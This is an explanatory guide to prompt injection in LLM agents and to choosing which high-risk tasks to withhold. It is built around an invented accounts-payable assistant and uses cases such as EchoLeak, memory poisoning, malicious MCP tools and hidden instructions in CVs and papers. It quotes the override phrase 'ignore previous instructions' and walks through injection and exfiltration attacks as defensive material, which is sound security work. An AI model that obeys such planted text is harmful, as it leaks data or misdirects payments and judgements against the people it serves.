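# Deciding which high-risk tasks to withhold from language models that can be manipulated through their inputs

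## Why text that a language model reads can take control of it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Often the model was only asked to summarise or check that text, which may be an email, a web page or an invoice. No known defence is certain to stop the attack. An organisation that wants a model to pay invoices, run code, send messages or judge applicants therefore has to decide which of these tasks to give it, under what limits, and which to withhold.

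### How instructions and outside text end up in one stream

A large language model takes a sequence of text and calculates which tokens (words or fragments of words) are likely to come next. It adds one token to the end of the text and keeps running again on the longer sequence until it has written a full reply.

Text alone cannot move money, so developers give the model tools, which are functions it can call to read data or act, such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many such rounds. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other government cyber security agencies, describes agents as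 pursuing underspecified objectives without continuous human intervention.

Suppose a software company wants an agent to fix bugs. The developer writes a prompt telling the model to inspect a bug report and repair the faults, but the report's text comes from whoever filed it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses this example and writes the model's task as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The model receives the result as a single string, and joining the two parts does not stop a stranger who files a report from putting instructions into d. Untrusted input is any content that reaches the model and that an outsider could have written or altered.

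Developers use special markers to label their own instructions, the user's messages, the model's own output and the results of tools. Each label has a rank, and the model should use a tool result as information but never obey it as a command. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how models represent these roles internally, and found that they treat text that sounds like a trusted role much like that role, even when it has a different label. The labels influence what the model does with a passage, but they don't prevent the model from treating it as an instruction.

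### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), the post that named the attack, gives an example from Riley Goodside. He asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a joke phrase instead, and the model did.

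Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. Greshake et al. (2023) introduced this form of attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that people had until then assumed the user was the one prompting the model. They demonstrated attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat, by planting text where the model was likely to retrieve it.

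*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a harmless example. A hypothetical system for recruiters instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and then includes the candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has steered a system they have no access to.

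The recruiter may have no way of noticing, because a model can process characters that a screen does not display, as *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, mentions. In a nearly identical CV example in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), the employer relies on the model's recommendations, so the hiring staff give the cheating candidate extra attention.

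Direct and indirect attacks call for different precautions. Restricting who can type into a system helps against direct attacks, because the person typing is the attacker. In an indirect attack, that person is usually a victim, since the model may disregard the user's request along with the developer's instructions. A company that has a model read job applications or supplier invoices lets strangers write part of the model's input.

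### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have dealt with a similar attack before, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a website form that expects, say, a surname. If the site builds its query by pasting the visitor's text into a command, the database cannot distinguish that text from the programmer's, and it may run the visitor's fragment as well. David C agrees that in both attacks data ends up working as an instruction, but argues in the post that the resemblance misleads people about the remedy.

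The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it ("find the customer whose surname is ___") and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the gap. The database interprets the command without looking at the value. It then only compares the value with the surnames on file, even if the value reads like SQL. Rewording an attack does not help the attacker, because the defence does not depend on recognising attacks.

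This works because instructions and data are different things to a database engine. David C describes instructions as something the engine does, and data as something it stores or uses in a query. The same difference exists in computer memory, where attackers long exploited buffer overflows, flaws that let input data run as program code. Processors eventually gained a setting that marks regions of memory as data and prevents them from running as code.

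A language model has no separate place to put the CV. Inside the model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The developer's instruction and the candidate's hidden line both enter the calculation of that token in the same way, so a programmer cannot build the equivalent of a parameterised query.

Existing defences try to add the missing distinction between instructions and data afterwards. Some detect injection attempts, some train the model to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and others mark for the model which passages are data. David C accepts that marking outside content makes an attack harder. Blocking suspicious phrases is less effective, since an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. All these methods change how often an attack succeeds, which an organisation can measure, but none gives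 the assurance that a parameterised query gives against SQL injection. Within days of naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a different, older problem, the confused deputy. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use and saved them in its home directory, where the staff had given it permission to write files.

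The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

According to Hardy, the code that wrote the output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The problem arose because the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them.

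Tymshare addressed this by adding a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file, so a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. Hardy preferred a more thorough solution called a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and no customer had a capability for the billing file.

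Both repairs depend on the compiler using separate code for its two purposes. One part wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right authority. A language model has no such parts. Its next tool request may depend on both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email, and nobody can identify which part acts for the stranger. This is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that it lacks the remedy available for a classical confused deputy.

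This confusion can do more damage when the model can call tools. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to every one of those tools. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who has compromised a minor tool in the agent's workflow then uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent taking every action. David C therefore puts more weight on ordinary software that limits what the system can do than on filters that inspect text. These limits include least privilege (a program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it) and the rule that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote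 the text it is processing.

### How firm the conclusion is

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. David C tells the people who own that risk that no product will remove it, and that a system whose security cannot tolerate it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The risk owners therefore have to decide whether to use an LLM for the task at all, and everything later in the process depends on that decision.

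Others in the field agree about the weakness. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at a conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). OWASP ranks it first among threats to language model applications. OpenAI has compared such attacks to scams and social engineering and conceded that they are unlikely ever to disappear completely, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. This admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI sells the products in question.

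OpenAI's comparison also gives a good reason not to ban models from every sensitive task, since fraudsters deceive employees too and companies still let employees pay invoices. But companies do so with spending limits and second signatures, and Fogel warns that controls that worked for human operators can fail when an agent does the work. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands even helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed.

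David C's claim is a judgement about current models and comes with hedges: prompt injection "may never" go away, and there is "a good chance" that nobody will fix it as they fixed SQL injection. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, try to prove something stronger. They imagine an ideal observer who sees a piece of the model's internal representation and guesses whether it came from trusted instructions or untrusted content, each being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

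½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce representations with identical distributions and 1 if the distributions never overlap. For single tokens some overlap is certain, since words like "you" and "should" occur in both sources and have the same encoding. For the later stages of the calculation, where context has changed the encoding, Pant and colleagues assume it. They add that an attacker can phrase the same content in endlessly many ways while training covers only finitely many. They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that mere phrasing never changes a decision such as whether to call a tool.

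The argument supports only the claim that finite training cannot guarantee how a model will respond to phrasings it was not trained on. The final step of the proof concludes, without justification, that the model fails on one of them. The theorem also covers only models with no enforced separation between instructions and data. Pant and colleagues exclude designs that process the two in separate encoders, and systems in which a program outside the model authorises each tool call. Developers can build systems of the second kind around today's models.

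*The Defense Trilemma* (2026), another preprint, examines wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it cannot make every output safe. Safe prompts pass unchanged right up to the boundary with unsafe ones, so at least one prompt on the boundary must also pass unchanged, and the wrapper can change the prompts closest to it only slightly. The result does not apply to a filter that abruptly blocks some prompts, because such a filter can treat similar prompts very differently. Neither preprint rules out a future model that reliably separates instructions from data.

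### Which capabilities count as high-risk

A high-risk capability is one that an attacker could use to do serious harm. These include irreversible or costly actions, such as paying a supplier, deleting records, running code or sending a message in the organisation's name. Access to sensitive data is also high-risk, because an agent that can read customer files may leak them even if it cannot change them.

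Models that judge people are easier to overlook. A model that scores CVs needs no tools and only outputs a recommendation, so an inventory of dangerous tools would leave it out. Yet a hidden line in one CV can deprive another, honest applicant of an interview, and that applicant will probably never learn why.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but each organisation still has to work out which of its own tasks meet that description. The NCSC, one of those partners, issued interim advice in August 2026 while it prepares formal guidance. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC asks organisations to check regularly that an agent's autonomy remains proportionate to their tolerance for risk.

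An organisation deciding which tasks to withhold first lists what the system reads, what it can reach and what it can do, then screens for dangerous combinations of the three. Next, it estimates how often an attack would succeed and sets the level of risk above which it will not deploy. If a task exceeds that level, the organisation can redesign it so that untrusted text cannot determine the model's actions, or require a person's approval. It withholds any task that still exceeds the level, and reconsiders the decision when the models or defences change.

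## Listing what the system reads, what it can reach and what it can do

An organisation deciding which tasks to give a model starts with a table that has a row for each input, data source and tool. The table records who can write to each input, how sensitive the data in each source is, what effect each tool has, and whether anyone can undo that effect.

An invented example illustrates each step of the decision. A company has 400 suppliers and receives about 1,000 invoices a month, averaging £2,000 each. It wants to use an accounts-payable assistant, an agent that handles its bills. The assistant reads supplier emails, the attached invoices, and the ledger, where the company records what it owes and which bank accounts to pay. It can reply to emails, change a supplier's bank details and release payments. The bank limits the assistant's payments to £250,000 a day.

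| Row | Type | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails | Input | Anyone who knows the address can write one |
| Invoices | Input | Suppliers write them, and so can anyone posing as a supplier |
| Ledger | Data source | Very sensitive: prices, debts and bank details for 400 suppliers |
| Reply to an email | Tool | Sends text outside the company; nobody can reliably recall it |
| Change bank details | Tool | Redirects a supplier's future payments; staff can restore the details, but not money already sent |
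| Release a payment | Tool | Moves up to £250,000 a day; the company may never recover it |

Each action needs its own row. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, distinguishes between approving a familiar service and approving every action it offers. A single row for "accounting software" would hide the difference between looking up a supplier and changing the bank account it is paid into.

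The entry for a tool should describe its effect on the business. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The agent may have permission to pay that vendor that amount, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, which was never part of the agent's task. A company that described the tool only as "makes payments" would overlook that commitment.

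The ledger also needs a row among the inputs. When the assistant records an invoice, it copies the supplier's description of the goods into the ledger, and it reads that description again whenever it looks up the supplier. Only staff and the assistant have permission to edit the ledger, but suppliers wrote some of its text. Each input's row should therefore list everyone whose words can end up in it, including people who have no account on the system.

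A model's output needs a row too if people act on it, as recruiters do on CV scores.

### Tracing paths from outsiders to effects

Once the table is complete, the company traces every path by which an outsider's input could cause an effect that matters. Security engineers call this source-sink analysis. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

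In ordinary software, an engineer can trace data through the code and see which functions receive it. This is much harder with an agent, because everything the model reads during a session stays in its working input and can influence any later tool call. The safe assumption is that every input reaches every tool. The assistant has three inputs that contain outsiders' text (emails, invoices and ledger descriptions) and three tools, so the company has nine paths to examine, including some that the assistant's designers never intended.

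Some paths pass through a data source. A supplier could send an email instructing the assistant to look up what the company pays a competing supplier and include the figure in its reply. Outside researchers reported a similar attack on ChatGPT to OpenAI in 2025. An email that looked like a follow-up about restructuring contained instructions for ChatGPT to find an employee's name and address in the user's mailbox and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

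Other paths extend over several sessions. Suppose an invoice contains hidden text that makes the assistant change a supplier's bank details. A month later the assistant pays a genuine invoice from that supplier, and the money goes to the attacker, even though the second session contains no malicious instructions. The company therefore has to trace whatever the assistant writes to wherever the assistant or another system later reads it.

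The company can cross out a path only if something outside the model blocks it. OpenAI's enterprise guide calls this an independent boundary and gives the example of a coding agent that reads instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The agent may attempt both, but the code repository's rules should reject the changes. For the accounts-payable assistant, the bank's daily cap is an independent boundary, although it only limits the loss. An injection can override a line in the assistant's prompt that forbids changing bank details based on an email, so that line does not count as an independent boundary.

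### Measuring the worst outcome

The company can quickly estimate the impact with David C's test, which treats a successful injection as direct access to the agent's tools. In this case, a stranger would have a login for the mailbox, the ledger and the payment screen. They could replace the largest suppliers' bank details with their own and receive the company's payments on genuine invoices.

This test is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes the model never ignores an attack. Finance staff can use it without knowing anything about language models, but they have to estimate separately how likely the outcome is.

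OpenAI's guide defines an agent's reachable surface as the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. For the assistant, this includes the mailbox, the ledger, the company's bank account and every email address.

The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the security controls in place. The bank's cap reduces how much money an attacker could steal in a day. Nothing yet limits what the assistant could disclose about suppliers in its replies, so the blast radius still includes disclosure of the whole ledger.

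The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, which a person must approve before they are sent. The approval step stops the agent from sending a harmful reply by itself. But the agent has already read sensitive records, and it may be able to disclose them by another permitted route, such as opening a web address that contains the data. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data the agent can read and the routes by which it can send data out.

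The amount an attacker can steal can depend heavily on whether a check is independent of the assistant. Suppose a clerk confirms each morning that the previous day's payments went to the accounts listed in the ledger. If the assistant has changed those accounts, the payments still match and the clerk notices nothing. The first independent check comes when a supplier asks why it has not been paid, perhaps weeks later. The assistant could have sent the attacker up to £250,000 on every day in between. If the clerk instead used a copy of the bank details that the assistant could not edit, the clerk would discover the fraud the next morning, after a theft of at most £250,000.

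### Inputs that people forget to list

The company's first table leaves out the notes that the assistant keeps between sessions and the outside firm's software that it uses to extract figures from invoices. It also leaves out the error log that the assistant reads when a payment fails and the messages it receives from a purchasing agent, which orders goods for the company.

| Missing input | Who can write to it |
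|---|---|
| Stored notes | Anyone whose email or invoice the assistant has made notes on |
| Invoice-reading software | The outside firm that runs it, and anyone who breaks into that firm |
| Error log | Anyone whose text the system copies into the log |
| Purchasing agent's messages | Anyone whose text the purchasing agent reads |

These four additions raise the number of inputs from three to seven and the number of paths to examine from nine to at least 21.

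### Stored memory

Many agents have a memory, software that saves information from one session and adds it to the model's input in later ones. Memory poisoning is an attack that gets malicious text into this memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left its input.

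Yang and colleagues tested this on five open-source memory systems. They gave an agent a series of tasks, each in a fresh session, and added the attacker's text to a single tool result in the first session. The later tasks were ordinary. When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. The range rose to 30% to 71% when another model had refined the attack text for each system.

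A memory that already holds a lot of harmless material gives some protection, but not reliably. In another test, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations before the attack. The attack never affected a later task with the Letta system, but it did in 45% of runs with Memora. The memory row should therefore name the product, since a result for one system is weak evidence about another.

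The row should also record how information gets into the memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways this happens:

- The agent reads an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The developer has told the agent to save anything relevant, and the agent judges that a passage qualifies.
- The software condenses a long conversation into a summary and stores it.
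- The agent turns a task it has completed into a procedure for reuse.

A company that only looks for "remember this" commands would miss the other three. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the same model. On average, attacks got malicious content into Hermes's memory 67% of the time, compared with 34% for OpenClaw, because Hermes saves information more freely. Hermes also loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to search for a stored entry. Planted entries influenced a later session 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. These figures come from a single model, and some tests gave the agent the malicious text directly instead of having it fetch an email or web page.

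Poisoned entries are hard to find afterwards. Dash and colleagues note that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from, and a poisoned entry need not look like a command. In one of their examples, a document describes re-entering a password on a certain website as standard procedure for staying connected to the Wi-Fi. The best of the four existing prompt injection detectors they tried, used as supplied, caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable patterns such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary information.

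Commercial assistants have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks that caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about the user. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, says researchers have so far demonstrated memory poisoning more often than criminals have used it. He recommends that companies first find out where their AI systems retain information between sessions and what those systems may do with it. He adds that testing an assistant in one sitting reveals little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory.

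### Connectors, skills and tool descriptions

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. An MCP server, often run by another company, offers an agent one or more tools. The server supplies a written description of each tool, which the model reads when choosing what to use, so the tool's publisher writes part of the model's input before anyone has used the tool.

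The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Tools can also return instructions to the model along with their results. Attackers may publish malicious tools under names that resemble those of legitimate tools. A legitimate tool may also load new packages while it runs, bringing in code that nobody at the organisation has reviewed.

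Some agents also use skills, which are written instructions that go straight into the model's input. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* covers a white paper by the vendor Noma Security that contrasts skills with MCP servers. Staff can log what an agent sends to an MCP server and what comes back. A skill's effect depends on the rest of the conversation, so staff cannot work it out in advance the way they could by reading source code. An inventory needs to include skills even though they may look like documentation.

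In November 2026, Ox Security, another vendor, published an analysis of 542,207 open-source software components, including MCP servers and skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code during installation or import, a more traditional warning sign. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, none ran code during installation or import, and 44% told agents to send data out. These percentages cover only components Ox had already flagged, so they don't show how common malicious connectors are overall. Ox also sells security products, so it benefits if companies worry about the problem. Still, the figures suggest that scanning only for malicious code would miss many attacks.

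A connector can also become more dangerous after the company has approved it. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data or send it to a new destination. It recommends recording each connector's owner and expected effect, and blocking any new action until the owner has reviewed it. For example, if the software that reads the company's invoices gained a function to edit supplier records, that function would need its own row in the table.

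Watching for changes between versions would not have exposed 82% of the MCP servers, which Ox found were already malicious in the first version it observed. Ox also found that 67% ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled, where a customer cannot verify the code. A company using such a server has to assume that the publisher can change the server's behaviour at any time.

### Logs, other agents and tools that are dangerous together

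David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. A log of the inputs helps investigators, but it will also contain the text of any attack. If the assistant later reads the log to find out why a payment failed, it reads the attacker's instructions again. Any log that an agent can read therefore belongs on the list of its inputs.

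The same is true of messages from other agents. The purchasing agent reads suppliers' catalogues, so a hidden instruction in a catalogue could influence what it tells the accounts-payable assistant. If the company lists those messages as internal, it will overlook a path from a stranger to its bank account through two models. OWASP (2025) includes insecure communication between agents, memory poisoning and compromised third-party components among its ten risks for agent systems, and reviewers can use the list to check for missing rows.

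In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an attacker gets in through a minor tool, which shows how an attack path can go unnoticed. The organisation evaluated the procurement agent's permissions only when it first deployed it. Over time, other agents came to rely on the agent's outputs and trust its actions. A reviewer who considered the tool by itself would have had little reason to worry, and a table drawn up at deployment would not have shown this later reliance.

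Tools can also be dangerous in combination even if each is harmless alone. OpenAI notes that a system with access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages outside could disclose that data, and it recommends testing such combinations as well as individual tools. The accounts-payable assistant has both abilities because it needs the ledger to check invoices and email to answer suppliers' questions. Each would look reasonable to someone reviewing the table row by row, so the company must also check the completed table for dangerous combinations.

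## Screening for dangerous combinations of inputs, data and actions

An organisation can use three quick rules to find dangerous combinations in its completed table without estimating how likely an attack is. If a task breaks a rule, the organisation either changes the task or justifies the exposure.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

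- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which includes any text or image an attacker could get in front of the model
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and external communication provides a way to send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. If an agent reads strangers' emails and the company's files but cannot send anything out, it may still obey the attacker, but the attacker receives no data.

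External communication is the hardest of the three to rule out, because an agent doesn't need an email tool to do it. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can pass on stolen information, even if it only loads an image. A link that the user clicks can do the same. One connector may also supply all three capabilities. For example, GitHub's official MCP server could read issues (bug reports and requests) filed by strangers, open private code repositories, and propose code changes that exposed their contents.

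This check concerns what happens when an attack gets past detection software, so having such software does not change the result. Vendors often claim their software catches 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported a flaw in it that they named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential data to the outsider. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to click anything.

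*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account, shows that Copilot had all three capabilities. It had access to private data because it could search the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. It was exposed to untrusted content because anyone could send messages to the mailbox.

The external communication was less obvious because it happened through the program that displayed Copilot's answers. That program automatically loaded some outside content, and the request for that content could carry data with it. Only employees could use Copilot, and it had no tool for sending email. A reviewer who looked only at its tools would have concluded that it could not communicate externally.

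An attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's working input. According to Ravia, this included the whole chat history, any documents and messages Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 (critical) and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild.

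Willison lists 14 reports of data theft through prompt injection that predate the EchoLeak attack, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) therefore overstate how new EchoLeak was when they call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production. Ravia makes a narrower claim, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at malicious material or severely limited what the attacker could take.

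Microsoft began work on the flaw in the spring, deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, so before the fix, a customer who noticed the dangerous combination could only have accepted it or kept Copilot switched off.

Reddy and Gujral describe two changes to Copilot. It now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, which makes the known attack harder. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. These options remove the untrusted content, but Copilot may miss relevant information as a result.

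Willison observes that vendors usually fix such flaws by closing the route the data took. Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences against indirect prompt injection, alongside data governance and asking for the user's consent. With known methods blocked, the agent still has access to private data and untrusted content, so an attacker who finds a new route can steal data again. Microsoft's *CVE 2026 42824* discloses another Copilot flaw, since fixed, that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Microsoft classified both flaws as command injection, but they may have worked differently.

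### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta only covers theft of data. An agent that never leaks anything could still delete records or pay a fraudster. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these harms too. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of the following properties within a session:

- Property A: the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs", such as an email from a stranger.
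- Property B: the agent "can have access to sensitive systems or private data", such as a payroll database.
- Property C: the agent "can change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance.

Meta intends the limit to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should work only under supervision, with a person approving its actions or some other reliable check in place.

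Meta took the idea partly from Willison and partly from the Chrome browser's developers, who adopted a similar rule in 2019. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, explains that Chrome's code may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chrome's developers can often comply by choosing a safer language, which users would hardly notice. Meta's rule is harder to follow because people want agents to have all three properties it restricts.

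Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new emails, looks through the user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email that instructs Email-Bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because Email-Bot reads spam (A), can access the inbox (B) and can send emails (C). Removing any one of these properties prevents the theft:

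- Without A, Email-Bot processes emails only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The attacker's instructions never reach the model.
- Without B, Email-Bot has no sensitive data or systems, perhaps because it runs in a test environment. The instructions reach the model but cannot do anything that matters.
- Without C, Email-Bot can send new emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The model may obey the attacker, but the data does not reach them.

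These options give different degrees of protection. Accepting emails only from friends fails if an attacker takes over a friend's account. Working in a test environment is safe, but Email-Bot could no longer manage a real inbox. Sending only to trusted recipients stops the theft but not another attack that Meta mentions, in which Email-Bot sends phishing messages to the user's friends. The friends are trusted recipients, so only a check of the draft would help.

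Developers can also follow the rule by restricting a property without removing the whole function. Meta describes a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private details, so it already has A and B. The developers restrict C by asking the user to confirm every booking or payment. They also prevent the assistant from visiting web addresses it has constructed, which could contain private details.

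### Changing properties during a session

An agent may need all three properties, but not at the same time. Meta allows it to switch from one pair to another during a session, as long as an attack can never complete the path from A through B to C. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C and researches a question on the internet. When it then gains access to internal systems (B), it loses its ability to communicate externally (C).

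If a web page hijacks the agent during the research, the agent has no private data to send. Once the agent can read internal data, it can no longer send anything out. Meta calls this a one-way switch. The attacker's text is still in the agent's working input, so if the agent regained external communication, it could send out the internal data it had read.

Meta's example mentions only disabling communication, but C also includes changing state. An agent still permitted to edit the internal systems could damage them on the attacker's instructions, so it should lose that permission too. Software outside the model has to enforce the switch.

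Starting a new session removes the attacker's text, unless the agent has saved it to memory. An agent with memory may therefore have property A from the start of a session.

### Dropping the model's privileges to those of the writer

David C recommends a rule that came from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A company would not let a random outsider use its privileged tools, so a model reading a random outsider's email should not be able to use them either.

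This rule directly addresses the confused deputy problem. The outsider who sent the EchoLeak email had no right to read the organisation's files, but Copilot read the email while it had the employee's access to them. Ravia similarly describes the flaw as an "underprivileged email" that reached privileged data through the model. Under the privilege-drop rule, Copilot would have lost access to internal files once it retrieved the email.

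Unlike the other two rules, this one also depends on who wrote the text. A model that reads a colleague's message keeps whatever access that colleague has, while one that reads a stranger's message keeps almost none. If a session contains text from several people, the cautious approach is to leave the model only the privileges they all share.

Applying the rule strictly would make many assistants much less useful. An employee who asks Copilot to compare a customer's email with an internal contract needs it to read both, but the customer has no right to see the contract. Applying the rule also requires identifying who wrote each passage. A sender's address can be false, and software may drop the author's name when it copies text into a database. If the system cannot identify the writer, it should treat the text as if a stranger wrote it.

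### When two properties are enough to do harm

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule because it includes changes of state, but objected to its diagram, in which Meta labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison argued that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. He added that making an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

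Suppose an agent answers questions on a company's public help page. It reads what visitors post and edits the page, but it does not have the lethal trifecta because it has no access to private data. A visitor's post could still instruct it to publish a false notice with a new bank account for customers' payments. Customers who trust the page would send their money to the attacker.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that do not matter to its user's security, such as an isolated test environment. On this reading, the help page is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and breaks the rule. Willison reports that Meta also changed the label in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

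Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the result now depends on what a reviewer considers sensitive. A reviewer who takes "sensitive" to mean confidential would approve the help-page agent, while one who considers what an attacker could do by editing the page would not. Reviewers should therefore look at each tool's effects, as well as the sensitivity of the data, before deciding whether an agent has property B.

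Software projects have a similar weakness when they let an agent sort reports from the public. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes how a prompt to the agent sorting issues for Cline, a coding tool, led to a compromise of Cline's production releases. An attack that starts with this seemingly harmless clerical task can affect everyone who installs a compromised release.

### Judgement tasks in which an interested party writes the input

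A model that ranks CVs passes both the lethal trifecta and Rule of Two checks because it cannot send messages or change records, even though it reads untrustworthy input and may have access to other applicants' personal details. A hidden line in a CV can still change the ranking.

Academic reviewing has the same weakness. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in research papers from 14 academic institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China. The instructions told AI systems to give the papers good reviews. A model needs no tools to review a paper, and the researchers who write its input have an interest in the result.

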